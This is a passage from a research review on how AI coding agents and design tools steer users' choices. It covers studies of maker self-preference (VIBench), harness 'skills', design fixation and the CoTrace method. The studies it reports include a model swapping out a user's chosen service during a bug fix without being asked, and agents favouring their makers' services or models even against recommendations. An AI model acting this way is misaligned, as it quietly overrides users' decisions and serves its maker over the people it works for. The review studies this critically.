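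The setting partly explains the contrast. The changes came from 1,832 projects in four languages, and an agent working on an existing program will normally use what is already there. Much of the variety among newly added libraries came from a few changes that created entire projects. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what agents prefer when the choice is open. They do suggest that an agent's default tools matter most at the start of a project and have little influence once its tools are established.

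In the records for Python projects, human reviewers accepted 65.5% of the changes that added a library and 76.1% of all changes. Reviewers may have objected to the libraries, but changes that add a library are probably also larger and riskier.

### Do people notice or override the defaults?

It is easier to measure whether people accept a model's change than whether they are aware of it. Zhang and colleagues showed people code in which a model had replaced a service, and 87% didn't notice the replacement and would have accepted the code. After learning about it, 60% worried that such changes undermined their control over decisions, and 46% said the change made their experience worse. Asking people once they know about a change comes closer to measuring endorsement than recording their approval alone. The answers also suggest that many people don't mind a replacement they failed to notice.

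In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) watched twenty students each solve four problems in Python, two with GitHub Copilot's chat and two with no outside help. With Copilot, the students spent less time generating ideas and had fewer "aha" moments, which the researchers counted only if the participant confirmed them. But raters judged 32 of the 40 assisted solutions correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones.

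The study also used embeddings to measure how similar the solutions were, counting only those that were at least partly correct. For algorithmic problems, which set limits on time or memory, the average distance between solutions to the same problem was 44.9% smaller with Copilot. Open-ended design problems, such as planning a calendar application, showed no reliable difference. That is a little surprising if assistants push people toward defaults, because design problems leave more choices open. Perhaps a problem with strict limits has a few standard answers, which Copilot supplies, while the answer to a design problem depends more on what the person asks for.

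The 44.9% may partly reflect the form of the solutions. About half of the unassisted solutions were pseudocode, were unfinished or contained errors, while 35 of the 40 assisted ones ran. As with the revised essays, an embedding can place two texts far apart because of how they are written, so it may separate a sketch in English from a working program that uses the same algorithm. The direct comparison also covers only two problems, although the result held in every alternative analysis that Saghi and colleagues tried.

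One student described "a pressure to just give up and ask for an answer" when Copilot was available, but of the 16 who had Copilot write most of the code, 11 checked the result by hand for quality and for whether it followed their own approach. Such a check can catch a departure from a plan, but it doesn't help someone who had no plan or who would have rejected the assistant's choice only after seeing an alternative.

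Experience probably affects how readily people accept an assistant's defaults. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 observed work sessions with a survey of 99 experienced developers, and concluded that they don't practise "vibe coding", in which people trust the assistant instead of reviewing its code. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 27% of developers usually kept their tool's default model. This suggests that they don't accept every default, although choosing a model is different from checking which libraries it installs. By contrast, *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) describes how people without training type a simple request for a website and the model chooses the technologies, code structure and appearance.

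None of these studies measures how far defaults steer real projects. To measure this, researchers would need to run the hypothetical database experiment with assistants whose defaults are known and different.

### When a strong default is good engineering

A popular tool is often the better choice for someone working with an assistant. It has more documentation, more people who can maintain it and usually more of its bugs already fixed. Models also write better code for it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages and found that they did better in the more popular ones. A user who insists on an obscure language may therefore get code with more errors. The advantage can also grow, since developers who choose a language because assistants handle it well produce more code for later models to learn from. Defaults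 that suit each project can therefore make software as a whole less varied.

The same default can suit one project and pull another away from its user's aims. Python is a poor choice for a low-latency trading platform because the user has asked for speed. Replacing Dragonfly was worse, because the user had already picked a free tool and asked only for a bug fix. A small in-memory cache is a good default for a program that runs as a single process, even if a model writes one every time. Home-made login code is harder to judge. Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code wrote its own for the Python project in every answer that made a choice. This avoids a monthly bill, but it leaves the owner responsible for security that a specialist company might handle better.

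Researchers could separate habit from judgment by changing the requirements and keeping everything else the same. For example, they could ask a model for a booking page for one user, then a hundred, then a hundred thousand. A model exercising judgment should change its tools at some point, so one that picks the same database each time is probably following a habit, unless that database suits all three cases. Twist and colleagues did a rough version of this when they chose projects that suit Python badly, and most of the models did poorly.

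Such a test covers only the requirements that a user states. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on building two systems with AI-generated code, found that vague prompts often produced parts that worked but didn't form a complete design, so the developers had to spell out the constraints themselves. The volunteer at the rowing club wouldn't have known to do that. She never mentioned her most important requirement, that somebody who couldn't program should be able to take over the page. An assistant could have found this out by asking. In Ong and Vikati's first study, Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of choosing a tool in 136 of its 2,430 responses.

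## Coding assistants and their makers' own services

Gemini replaced Dragonfly with a speech service from Google, its own maker. That alone doesn't show favouritism, because DeepSeek's model also chose Google for nearly all of its speech-recognition programs, and DeepSeek has no known stake in Google's services. To find out whether models favour their makers, researchers need to compare each maker's model with models from companies that have nothing to gain. Catal and colleagues did this in May 2026 with a benchmark called VIBench. They call such favouritism *vertical integration bias*, after the economists' term for one company owning more than one stage of production.

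### Twenty scenarios and thirteen models

VIBench consists of 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as file storage, translation or text-to-speech. Several companies offer a comparable, documented service for each scenario. The researchers track five groups of services, or ecosystems: those of Amazon, Google, Alibaba, IBM, and Microsoft together with OpenAI. Each scenario contains four small tasks. In the messaging scenario, for example, the model has to write programs that publish a message, read one, set aside messages that fail, and send a batch.

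Each VIBench task comes in three forms. One describes the task in a sentence, and another supplies a partly written program with gaps to fill. The third lists suitable services from several companies in random order and lets the model use one of them or any other that fits. All three require an outside provider, so VIBench measures which company a model picks when it can't write the custom code that Amplifying found so common.

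Ten of the 13 models are affiliated, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. Because OpenAI and Microsoft are partners, OpenAI's models count as tied to both companies' services. The three control models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, come from companies with no known tie to any of the five ecosystems. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced 15,600 programs.

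Keyword rules then assigned each program to an ecosystem based on the libraries, web addresses and service names it contained. A program that used both Amazon's and Google's libraries counted as half a choice for each. Two of the researchers labelled 400 programs by hand, agreed on 93% of them and resolved their disagreements on the rest. The team refined the rules using the same 400 programs, so the rules' 99% match with the final labels probably overstates their accuracy a little.

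### Subtracting the controls' choices

The score for an affiliated model is

VIB = Σ wₛ(pₛ − cₛ),

where pₛ is the share of the model's programs in scenario s that use its maker's ecosystem, cₛ is the same share for the control models, and wₛ is the fraction of the model's programs that come from that scenario. Suppose a Google model uses Google in 60% of its storage programs and 20% of its translation programs, while the controls use Google in 45% and 25%. The differences are +15 and −5 points. If the model wrote equally many programs for each scenario, its score is (15 − 5)/2 = +5 points.

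Gemini 2.5 Flash had the study's largest score for single programs. It used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs. The three controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%, so Gemini's score is 47.0 − 28.2 = +18.8 points. The table gives the scores for all ten models. "Direct" means the model wrote one program from one prompt, and "agentic" means it built a whole set of files.

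| Model | Ecosystem | Direct | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
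| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |

In direct generation, six of the ten models favoured their makers' ecosystems by a statistically significant margin, and each of the five companies had at least one such model. But two models leaned significantly the other way. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services less often than any of the controls did. The ten direct scores average only about 3 points, so a tie to a provider doesn't reliably predict which way a given model will lean.

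The scores for IBM and Alibaba are small partly because models rarely use either company's services. Granite 4.0 H Small, an IBM model, chose IBM in 3.2% of its programs, compared with an average of 0.2% for the controls. The relative difference is large, but a developer would seldom notice it, since the model chose Google in 41.7% of its programs.

### How good are the controls?

Subtracting the controls' rate is less reliable when the controls' rates differ, as they do for Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score would be +13.3 points with Mistral as the only control and +28.1 with Grok as the only control. Both figures lie outside the published 95% confidence interval of 13.9 to 23.5. The interval is that narrow because Catal and colleagues resampled the prompts but kept the same three controls, so it excludes uncertainty about which models make suitable controls.

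Nova-2 Lite, another affiliated model, chose Google in 44.7% of its programs, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. If Nova-2 Lite and Granite 4.0 H Small had been the controls, Gemini's score would have been about +4 points instead of +18.8. Part of Gemini's apparent preference for Google in direct generation may therefore be a tendency it shares with some models from rival companies.

In all five companies' ecosystems, one of the two models affiliated with the company was the heaviest user among the 13 models. If affiliation made no difference, that would happen about 15% of the time in any one ecosystem, so five out of five is unlikely to be luck.

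None of this explains why the models lean toward their makers. Google may train Gemini on more of its own documentation and sample code than other companies use, and IBM may tune Granite for customers who already have IBM accounts. Such training differences follow affiliation, so subtracting the controls doesn't remove their effects. The resulting leanings would still count as model preferences and would still steer a project. Catal and colleagues write that their results are not evidence of intent, causal self-preferencing or any mechanism inside the models.

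### Ten files at a time

In the agentic test, seven affiliated models and the three controls worked inside OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model create files and run code. Each model had to write ten files per run. Four matched the four tasks from direct generation, and two were helpers that held shared settings and data formats. The last four did jobs that didn't depend on the service chosen for the first four. In the messaging scenario, the last four summarised results, checked messages for unsafe content, translated messages and stored a record of them.

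Catal and colleagues calculated the agentic scores from the four matching files. All seven affiliated models scored significantly above the controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 71.4% of these files, compared with 32.2% for the controls, and no other company's model had a rate close to Gemini's. The result therefore depends much less on the choice of controls than the result for single programs does.

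Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google services less often than the controls in direct generation, but more often as an agent. Its rate rose from 23.8% to 48.5%, while the controls' average rose by only 4 points. Someone who tested the model only on single programs would have wrongly concluded that it didn't favour Google.

A higher agentic score doesn't always mean that a model used its maker's services more. GPT-5.4 chose Microsoft or OpenAI slightly less often as an agent (26.8%) than in response to single prompts (27.7%). Its score rose because the controls' rate fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. Both Gemini models, however, chose their maker's services much more often as agents.

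The team repeated the experiment using OpenAI's Agents SDK instead of the original agent software. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Pro still scored high, at +37.2 and +22.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score halved to +8.1, and the IBM and Alibaba models' scores fell to about zero. The large effects are therefore fairly robust, but the small ones may depend on the agent software.

### Listing the alternatives

Showing a model a list of available services does not reliably reduce its preference for its own maker's. In direct generation, the list lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from +30.9 points with a plain description to −3.5, but it raised the scores of several other models. GPT-5.4 Mini went from +1.0 to +9.1, and Granite 4.0 H Small from +0.5 to +7.3. This may be because the list names the maker's own service as well as its competitors'. Models rarely suggested IBM's services unprompted, so Granite, an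 IBM model, may have chosen them more often because the list included them.

When the models worked as agents, the list made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored +39.3 without it and +39.1 with it, but it cut Nova Pro's score from +51.0 to +10.6. The difference between direct and agentic work therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Agentic work raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 8 points with a plain description and by more than 42 with the list.

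The order of the list also affected agents' choices. In a separate test, selected affiliated models used their makers' services 67.3% of the time when those services came first and 30.2% when they came last. This 37-point gap is nearly as large as the biggest affiliation effect in the study. When the list omitted the maker's service, the models used it only 0.7% of the time, although the prompt still allowed it. Users can apparently override a model's leaning almost completely by writing a shortlist, but only if they know the alternatives well enough to write one.

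### From the first file to the later ones

A single choice matters more if the rest of the project follows it. To measure this, Catal and colleagues took the runs where the first file used the model's affiliated ecosystem and calculated that ecosystem's average share of the four later files. They call this cascade persistence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 149 of 197 runs (75.6%). When it did, it also chose Google for 90.3% of the later files. GPT-5.4 Mini started with Microsoft or OpenAI in 40.9% of runs, and in those runs it chose them for 79.3% of the later files. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with Google, it chose Google for only 51.2% of the later files. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba for 77.8% of the later files after starting with it, but it did so in only nine runs, and the confidence interval is 44% to 100%.

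These figures don't show whether the first choice influenced the later ones, because the paper doesn't report how often Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in later files after starting with another company. A persistence of 90.3% is compatible with either a high or a low rate. If the rate were 85%, the first choice would hardly have mattered, because the model would have used Google for those jobs anyway, whereas a rate of 20% would mean the first choice mattered a great deal.

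The later jobs may also favour certain companies from the start. Many of them involve summarising, translating or moderating text, and any model might choose Google or OpenAI for such work. Publishing the control models' choices for the same files would help show how much of the persistence comes from the jobs.

Even if the first choice influences the rest, the model may just be keeping the project consistent. A developer who already has a Google account, bill and password file has good reason to use Google for translation too. Catal and colleagues argue that consistency within one task can't fully explain the result, because the later files are separate tasks. They are right, but using one company across a project can be sensible too. The agents also saw the descriptions of all ten files before writing the first, so they could have chosen one company to cover everything.

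An experimenter could separate consistency with existing code from favouritism by writing a project's first file in advance and randomly choosing its provider. Gemini would be showing favouritism if it kept returning to Google in projects that started with Amazon, but not if it continued with Amazon as consistently as with Google. Either way, each additional file tied to one company would make leaving that company more expensive for the project's owner. VIBench has no user in the loop, so finding out how many owners would have objected requires records of real conversations.

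### The model and the software around it

OpenCode belongs to none of the companies whose models VIBench tests. Many developers instead use a model maker's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which adds instructions and tools to the model. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, suggests that these additions can matter more than the model.

In one experiment, researchers gave each agent 25 programs that needed an AI feature but didn't yet use any company's AI library. When free to choose, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code picked Anthropic's library more than 80% of the time, and GPT-5.3 in Codex picked OpenAI's essentially every time. The researchers then described the rival's library as faster and better documented, citing invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's library in 88% of runs.

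When the same Opus 4.6 ran without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's library only 22% of the time, and 16% when the prompt praised OpenAI's. Because the model was the same, something in Claude Code must account for most of the difference. The article points to a "skill", a packaged set of instructions that Claude Code loads when a task involves Anthropic's library. In one run, the model's written reasoning cited this skill as a reason to use Claude. The reasoning also correctly noted that the benchmarks seemed designed to push it toward OpenAI, so some of its resistance may have been a reasonable response to that pressure. Removing only the skill from Claude Code would test the explanation directly.

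Ong, one of Amplifying's researchers, has argued that coding agents' preferences don't come from hidden system prompts, which he says are deliberately neutral. He attributes the preferences to training data, the working environment, vendors' influence and settings that users can change. His account is compatible with a skill favouring a maker's library, because a skill is part of the environment and can do this even if the main prompt names no product. Ong was also explaining choices of tools such as frameworks and databases, where the maker often has nothing to sell.

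The favouritism in *The Quiet Bundling* didn't extend to grading code, where neither agent gave meaningfully better marks to work labelled as its own company's. But when asked to appoint an AI model as the judge in, for example, a contract dispute, both agents almost always appointed their own if they had no list to choose from. Claude Code did so 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor, compared with 7% for the same model without Claude Code.

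Amplifying found a similar pattern with two products that AI companies had bought. Anthropic owns Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and OpenAI owns Statsig, which manages feature flags. In the comparison described earlier, Claude Code and Codex answered the same requests in the same projects. Claude Code recommended Bun in 63% of its answers about JavaScript runtimes, and Codex did so in 13%. Codex recommended Statsig in 27% of its answers about feature flags, and Claude Code never did.

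Each agent serves as a control for the other. If Bun were simply the best option, Codex should have recommended it more often. Ignorance doesn't explain the gaps either, because Codex mentioned Bun in 73% of its answers and Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28%. Still, each agent gave only 30 answers about runtimes, and two products can't establish a general rule. Amplifying warns that documentation, training data or default instructions could produce the same gaps without deliberate steering.

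### An agent that comes with its own hosting

Makers can also build the default into the product. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. They can also build apps, and Amplifying found that when they do, they default to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare's infrastructure, instead of separate outside services.

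In October 2026, Amplifying gave Dots and a rival agent, Meta's Muse, the same request for an app. Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's hosting service. Muse built apps that ran on a local machine and tried to open temporary connections so other people could reach them. In Amplifying's separate study of Muse, it used four combinations of tools but didn't finish making its apps public.

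Amplifying has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells tool makers advice on getting chosen by agents, and they have more reason to buy it if agents skip outside suppliers. But the finding is unsurprising given OpenAI's own documentation, which says Sites includes hosting, access controls, storage and a database. Without Sites, an agent would have to find these services elsewhere.

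The Dots result is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI's models prefer, since the company has given the agent a ready-made place to put its apps. It is much better evidence that the product as a whole steers projects, because the same request led to different suppliers with a different agent. Many users will welcome that. The rowing club's volunteer would have had a working page without opening accounts for a database and a host. But the club's bookings would then be on OpenAI's platform, and moving them later would mean replacing the host, the database and the member logins together.

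## Design tools and joint creative work

A text search can find a cloud service's name in a program, but not the look of a web page or the idea behind a cartoon character. Design researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of how much one example limits later designs. *Design fixation* means staying close to an example one has already seen. In a classic experiment, Jansson and Smith gave some designers a problem with an example solution and others only the problem. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the example stayed closer to it.

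An assistant can cause fixation without having any preference. If it happens to suggest a robot first, a designer may keep drawing robots, and if it had suggested a dragon, the designer might have kept drawing dragons. A model with a recurring style would pull many designers toward the same look, whatever each of them saw first. Most of the experiments measure only fixation.

### Sketching a chatbot with Midjourney

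Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. The researchers randomly split the participants into three groups of 20. One group had no further help, one could search Google Images, and one could use Midjourney, which makes pictures from written prompts.

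Two raters counted the features that each sketch shared with the example, and sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar ideas. The team then calculated three scores:

- Fixation = features shared with the example / 14
- Variety = (number of groups containing the person's sketches − 1) / 82
- Originality = 1 − (other participants with a sketch in the same group) / 59

A sketch with seven of the robot's features scores 0.5 for fixation. Someone whose sketches fall into four groups scores 3/82, or about 0.04, for variety. If six other people drew the same type of character, a sketch's originality score is 1 − 6/59, or about 0.90.

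The published estimates imply that a typical sketch shared about 24% of the robot's features when people had no help, 33% when they searched for images and 35% when they used Midjourney. Looking at pictures therefore added one or two features, and it made little difference whether they came from a search engine or a model. In the terms of the database example, Midjourney had a clear total effect but almost no excess over the control, image search.

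The paper also reports that Midjourney users produced fewer and less varied ideas than people without help. This evidence is weaker because both estimates are compatible with no effect, and the estimates for image search were lower than Midjourney's on both measures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues describe the effects on originality as negligible.

The prompts help explain the fixation. More than half of them contained "robot", "chatbot" or a similar word, and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots much like the example. When the images had more of the example's features, the sketches that followed tended to have more of them too (a correlation of 0.56). As with the autocomplete suggestions about bullying, this may only mean that people who already wanted a robot asked for one and then drew one.

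Some people avoided copying the robot but copied Midjourney's images instead. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled the generated images. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this *fixation displacement*. Their fixation score does not register this copying, because a woman's face shares few features with the robot. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) points out that this matters when researchers try to learn what people want by asking them to design with AI, because the finished design may reflect either the participant's wishes or the first thing the model produced.

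### Tools for producing more varied designs

Later studies disagree on whether image generators narrow people's ideas. *Inkspire* (2025) describes the experimental results as contradictory and proposes rough sketches instead of polished images. In interviews for *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), users complained that generated images repeated themselves. One said they had "imagined a variety, but it's pretty much the same option".

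Several teams have built tools to counter this, with some success. The eight people who tried *Expandora* (2025) used more varied prompts than they did with an ordinary image generator, and the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.67 to 0.48. However, the tool scored no better as a support for creativity overall. Users of *ControlGUI* (2025), which generates screen designs from a rough layout, rated the variety of its designs at 4.59 out of 7, compared with 3.56 for a version that took only written prompts.

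*Brief2Design* (2026) found no significant difference in image variety between its tool and the comparison system, even in two comparisons where prompt variety differed. Each test had only seven or eight pairs of observations, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

All three studies compare one AI tool with another. They show that a tool's design can affect variety, but none tested people working without AI, so even the better tool might produce a narrower range than people would working alone. Other experiments give the AI little room to steer. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) set tasks such as adding a "Help & Support" option to a menu, where the request determines most of the direction.

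### When the AI gives the instructions

In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model directs the work. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal by describing changes to a drawing made of code. From the third of 15 rounds, a *selector* first chose between the latest drawing and the previous one. An *instructor* then said what to change, and GPT-5 rewrote the code. People did both jobs in the human-led version, and GPT-5 did both in the AI-led version. The team ran each version three times for each of ten animals.

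Other people then rated how closely the drawings matched the original picture. The two versions started with similar ratings. Over the 15 rounds, ratings rose by 23% in the human-led version and fell in the AI-led one. The team also mixed the roles and tried leaving out the selector. The table gives the average ratings for the last three rounds.

| Instructor | Human selector | AI selector | No selector |
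|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.26 |
| AI | 2.27 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

When a human gave the instructions, an AI selector did at least as well as a human one. When GPT-5 gave the instructions, using GPT-5 as the selector was no better than having no selection, while a human selector helped considerably. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had trouble mainly with judging changes that followed its own instructions.

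GPT-5 rated the drawings about two points higher than people did. Its ratings showed no overall difference between the human-led and AI-led drawings, while people's ratings showed a gap of 0.68. In the early rounds, GPT-5 rated the AI-led drawings higher, although people rated the first drawings of each kind about equally. GPT-5 wrote the code in both versions, so its ratings show at most a preference for drawings that followed its own instructions.

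Hu and colleagues describe the decline in ratings when an AI led as a collapse, but the decline depended on the set-up. In the main experiment, GPT-5 read the drawing's code, while people saw the drawing. When GPT-5 saw only the drawing, the ratings stayed level over the rounds but were still 0.59 below the human-led ones. They also stayed level when Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro led. There is therefore better evidence that the models failed to improve the drawings than that the drawings got worse. All three models are now old, and the gap between AI-led and human-led ratings was already smaller for Claude than for GPT-5.

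The length of the instructions doesn't explain the result. GPT-5's instructions averaged 755 words and people's averaged 18, but limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. People mostly named what needed changing, whereas GPT-5 described the animal in detail. When people led three-quarters of the rounds and GPT-5 led the rest, the drawings still didn't improve over the rounds and ended at 2.23.

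The reference picture makes this a clear test because everyone knows what the result should look like. Most creative projects have no such picture, and the person's aim develops during the work.

### Rewriting an idea or asking about it

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) studied a more open task. They randomly assigned 486 people to one of five conditions and asked them to think of a new use for a car part, such as a camera or a steering wheel. Some worked alone, and others used GPT-4.1 as an ordinary chatbot. In the model-led condition, a person wrote an idea of up to ten words and the model rewrote it. In the two human-led conditions, the model offered suggestions or asked questions, and the person developed the idea.

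| Condition | Quality | Variety | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Model rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| Model suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |

Quality is the average of car-industry experts' ratings for originality and usefulness. Variety is the average distance between an idea's embedding and the centre of the other ideas in its condition. Ownership is how much people felt the idea was theirs, on a scale from 1 to 7.

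Model-led rewriting produced the best ideas and the least variety, so a model can improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike. In the animal drawings, the AI's lead made the work worse, but the tasks were different. GPT-4.1 had to improve a short idea once, with no fixed target to match, while GPT-5 had to find and correct faults in the drawings for 15 rounds.

The planned tests compared variety between the AI conditions, but not between those conditions and people working alone. Judging by the published averages and spreads, rewriting reduced variety relative to working alone and questions increased it by about as much, and neither difference looks due to chance. As with the revised essays, part of the loss may be a matter of wording. In a sample of 20 model-led conversations, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without adding anything.

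A second experiment asked 640 people to think of a product that British students could buy for under £40. Model-led rewriting again produced less varied ideas than questions did, but a new condition, in which the model led through several steps, did not differ reliably from questions. Suggestions had narrowed people's ideas in the first experiment, but here they led to more variety than either model-led condition. The narrowing seems to come more from people accepting a single rewrite than from using a model at all.

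A model can steer a project even when it asks questions. In the condition where GPT-4.1 asked questions, it also supplied facts and analogies. One participant planned to use car cameras for video calls, but changed the idea to a security system after the model mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared. Kim and colleagues would call this indirect influence.

*Reflexa* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to creative coding, in which artists write programs that produce moving or interactive images. Eighteen artists each spent 30 minutes with a plain chat assistant and 30 with Reflexa, in an order that varied between artists. Reflexa could ask them to justify a choice, look for connections or rethink their direction. It also offered ready-made effects and displayed a tree of earlier versions that artists could modify or merge.

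Three experts rated the Reflexa works higher for originality (3.67 against 3.27 out of 7) and novelty (3.67 against 3.33). The artists also rated their Reflexa works as more original, but their novelty ratings did not differ reliably. The version tree might have produced these gains even without the tool's questions, since it lets people try an idea without losing the last one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the parts separately.

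Reflexa's help favored some directions over others. In its "transformative" mode, the model was instructed to offer two or three "bold, subversive suggestions" and to write code for the new direction. One artist said the process "made me rethink what I was actually trying to express", which sounds more like endorsement than unwanted steering. But Reflexa offered every artist the same ready-made effects, and the study didn't measure whether their works became more alike.

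### Whose ideas last in a shared story

Comparing finished works doesn't show whether the people or the AI steered them. Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) examined influence turn by turn in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*. Over nine days, visitors to a museum event in Aarhus took turns with GPT-4o to write 27 stories, with each new visitor or group continuing where the last had stopped. The records contain 3,230 exchanges.

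The team used another language model, Mistral 7B, to measure how predictable each turn was. If the model gives a word a probability p, the word's surprise is −log₂ p bits, so a word with a one-in-eight chance has a surprise of 3 bits. *Novelty* is the average surprise of a turn's words, given the text before it. *Transience* is the average surprise of the text that follows, given the turn. The difference between them is called *resonance*:

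resonance = novelty − transience.

A turn has high resonance if it departs from the earlier story and the later story then follows it.

In an invented four-turn story, a visitor writes that a fisherman is mending his net at dawn, and the model adds that he hums as the sun rises. The visitor then makes the net speak in the voice of the fisherman's dead brother, and the model has the fisherman ask his brother where he has been. If the second, third and fourth turns have average surprises of 3, 8 and 4 bits, the talking net's resonance is 8 − 4 = 4. The two turns after the humming average 6 bits if they are equally long, so the humming's resonance is 3 − 6 = −3. The scores reflect that the story continued with the visitor's idea rather than the model's. If the model had ignored the voice and sent the fisherman out for herring, the fourth turn's surprise might have been 7 bits, which would have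 lowered the net's resonance to 1.

In the museum stories, visitors' turns were more novel than GPT-4o's. For each additional bit of novelty, resonance rose by 0.97 bits for visitors and 0.84 bits for GPT-4o. Fundal and colleagues conclude that people introduced more new ideas and influenced the stories more.

The slopes are weaker evidence for the second half of that conclusion than they seem. Resonance is calculated partly from novelty, so if the text after every turn were equally surprising, resonance would rise by exactly one bit for each bit of novelty, even if nobody ever took up an idea. The slopes show only that the text after a turn became slightly more surprising as the turn's novelty increased, by about 0.03 bits per bit for visitors and 0.16 for the model, a small difference in visitors' favour. But visitors' turns had higher transience on average, which favours the model, though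 a short or odd sentence may just give Mistral less to predict from.

GPT-4o wrote more cheerfully than the visitors, and its emotional tone rose and fell with theirs, but their tone showed no relation to the model's previous turn. When the team replaced the visitors with a second model, each model's tone followed the other's, and the stories covered a narrower range of meaning. However, the 768 visitor sessions brought many different people to the same stories, and the team had no stories written by people alone for comparison. The wider range in the visitors' stories may therefore come from the number of different people who contributed, rather than from having a human partner.

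These measures track wording across a whole turn, so finding out who set a particular requirement takes a different kind of tracing.

### Do models have a style of their own?

Few design studies test whether an assistant pulls people toward a style the model tends to produce. In the Midjourney experiment, the researchers supplied the example robot, so the fixation score measures the pull toward that robot. The animal drawings show that AI-led work moved away from its target, but not whether it moved toward a common look.

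The rewritten car ideas come closest to showing how an assistant steers a shared project. People started with different ideas of their own, so fixation on a shared example can't explain why the rewrites were more alike, but the model's wording might explain it.

Tests of models working alone find recurring styles. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) had models build websites for people with different characteristics. In a hand-coded sample of a GPT model's output, 24 of the 31 dark blue personal sites were for men, and pink and purple appeared only on sites for women. A model may therefore have several default styles that vary with the information it has about the user. Averaging over all users could hide this pattern.

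Toolmakers seem to know about the problem. *WebViSE* (2026), a system for generating websites, includes instructions not to use dark or neon colours unless the user's request supports them. The instructions also forbid replacing them with beige or cream just because those colours seem safe, and warn against "another house style". This suggests that its builders had seen one default replace another, but it doesn't measure either.

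*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* distinguishes fixation from the drift of many people's designs toward a dominant look. It reports no experiment with users. In one example, models gave a Japanese retail chain a sparse page and presented this as a cultural preference, although Japanese websites are often dense with information. The paper suggests that a tool should ask users about such choices before it generates anything. Of the six tools the researchers tried, only Replit asked for more detail, and only when the prompt was too short.

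The two effects may also share a cause. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) treats a model's training data as one large set of examples that all its users share. People who have never seen each other's work could then fixate on the same source. One remedy it discusses is to have the model answer as a particular person, such as "a software engineer who collects stamps", to get less typical designs.

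An experiment could separate fixation from model style by randomly giving people a first draft of a web page made by either a human designer or a model, then having them finish it alone or with that model. Fixation predicts that the finished page will resemble its first draft, whoever made it. If the model has its own style, pages finished with it should move toward that style, even when they started from a person's very different design. Hu and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could already check whether the drawings led by GPT-5, Claude and Gemini each drifted toward that model's own style.

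## Tracing who set each requirement in a conversation

Novelty and transience can show that a story followed a visitor's surprising turn, but they don't identify who set a particular requirement, such as logins for a web page. CoTrace, a method Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, identifies the requirements that came up in a conversation and estimates how much the person and the assistant each contributed to them. Because it traces goals instead of finished text, it can credit an assistant with ideas that the person typed.

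### Four stages and a formula

CoTrace treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements. "A one-day plan for New York" is an outcome, and "include a rest stop after lunch" is a requirement. Large outcomes can contain smaller ones, such as a plan for the afternoon. Language models do most of the work, in four stages:

1. Extract outcomes and actions. A model splits each message into small actions, such as asking a question or setting a limit, and links each one to an outcome. It labels an action "shaper" if it proposes a goal, idea or condition, "executor" if it carries out the work, and "other" if it does neither.
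2. Track requirements. A model lists the conditions that someone stated as binding, and records when the person or the assistant created, revised or deleted each one.
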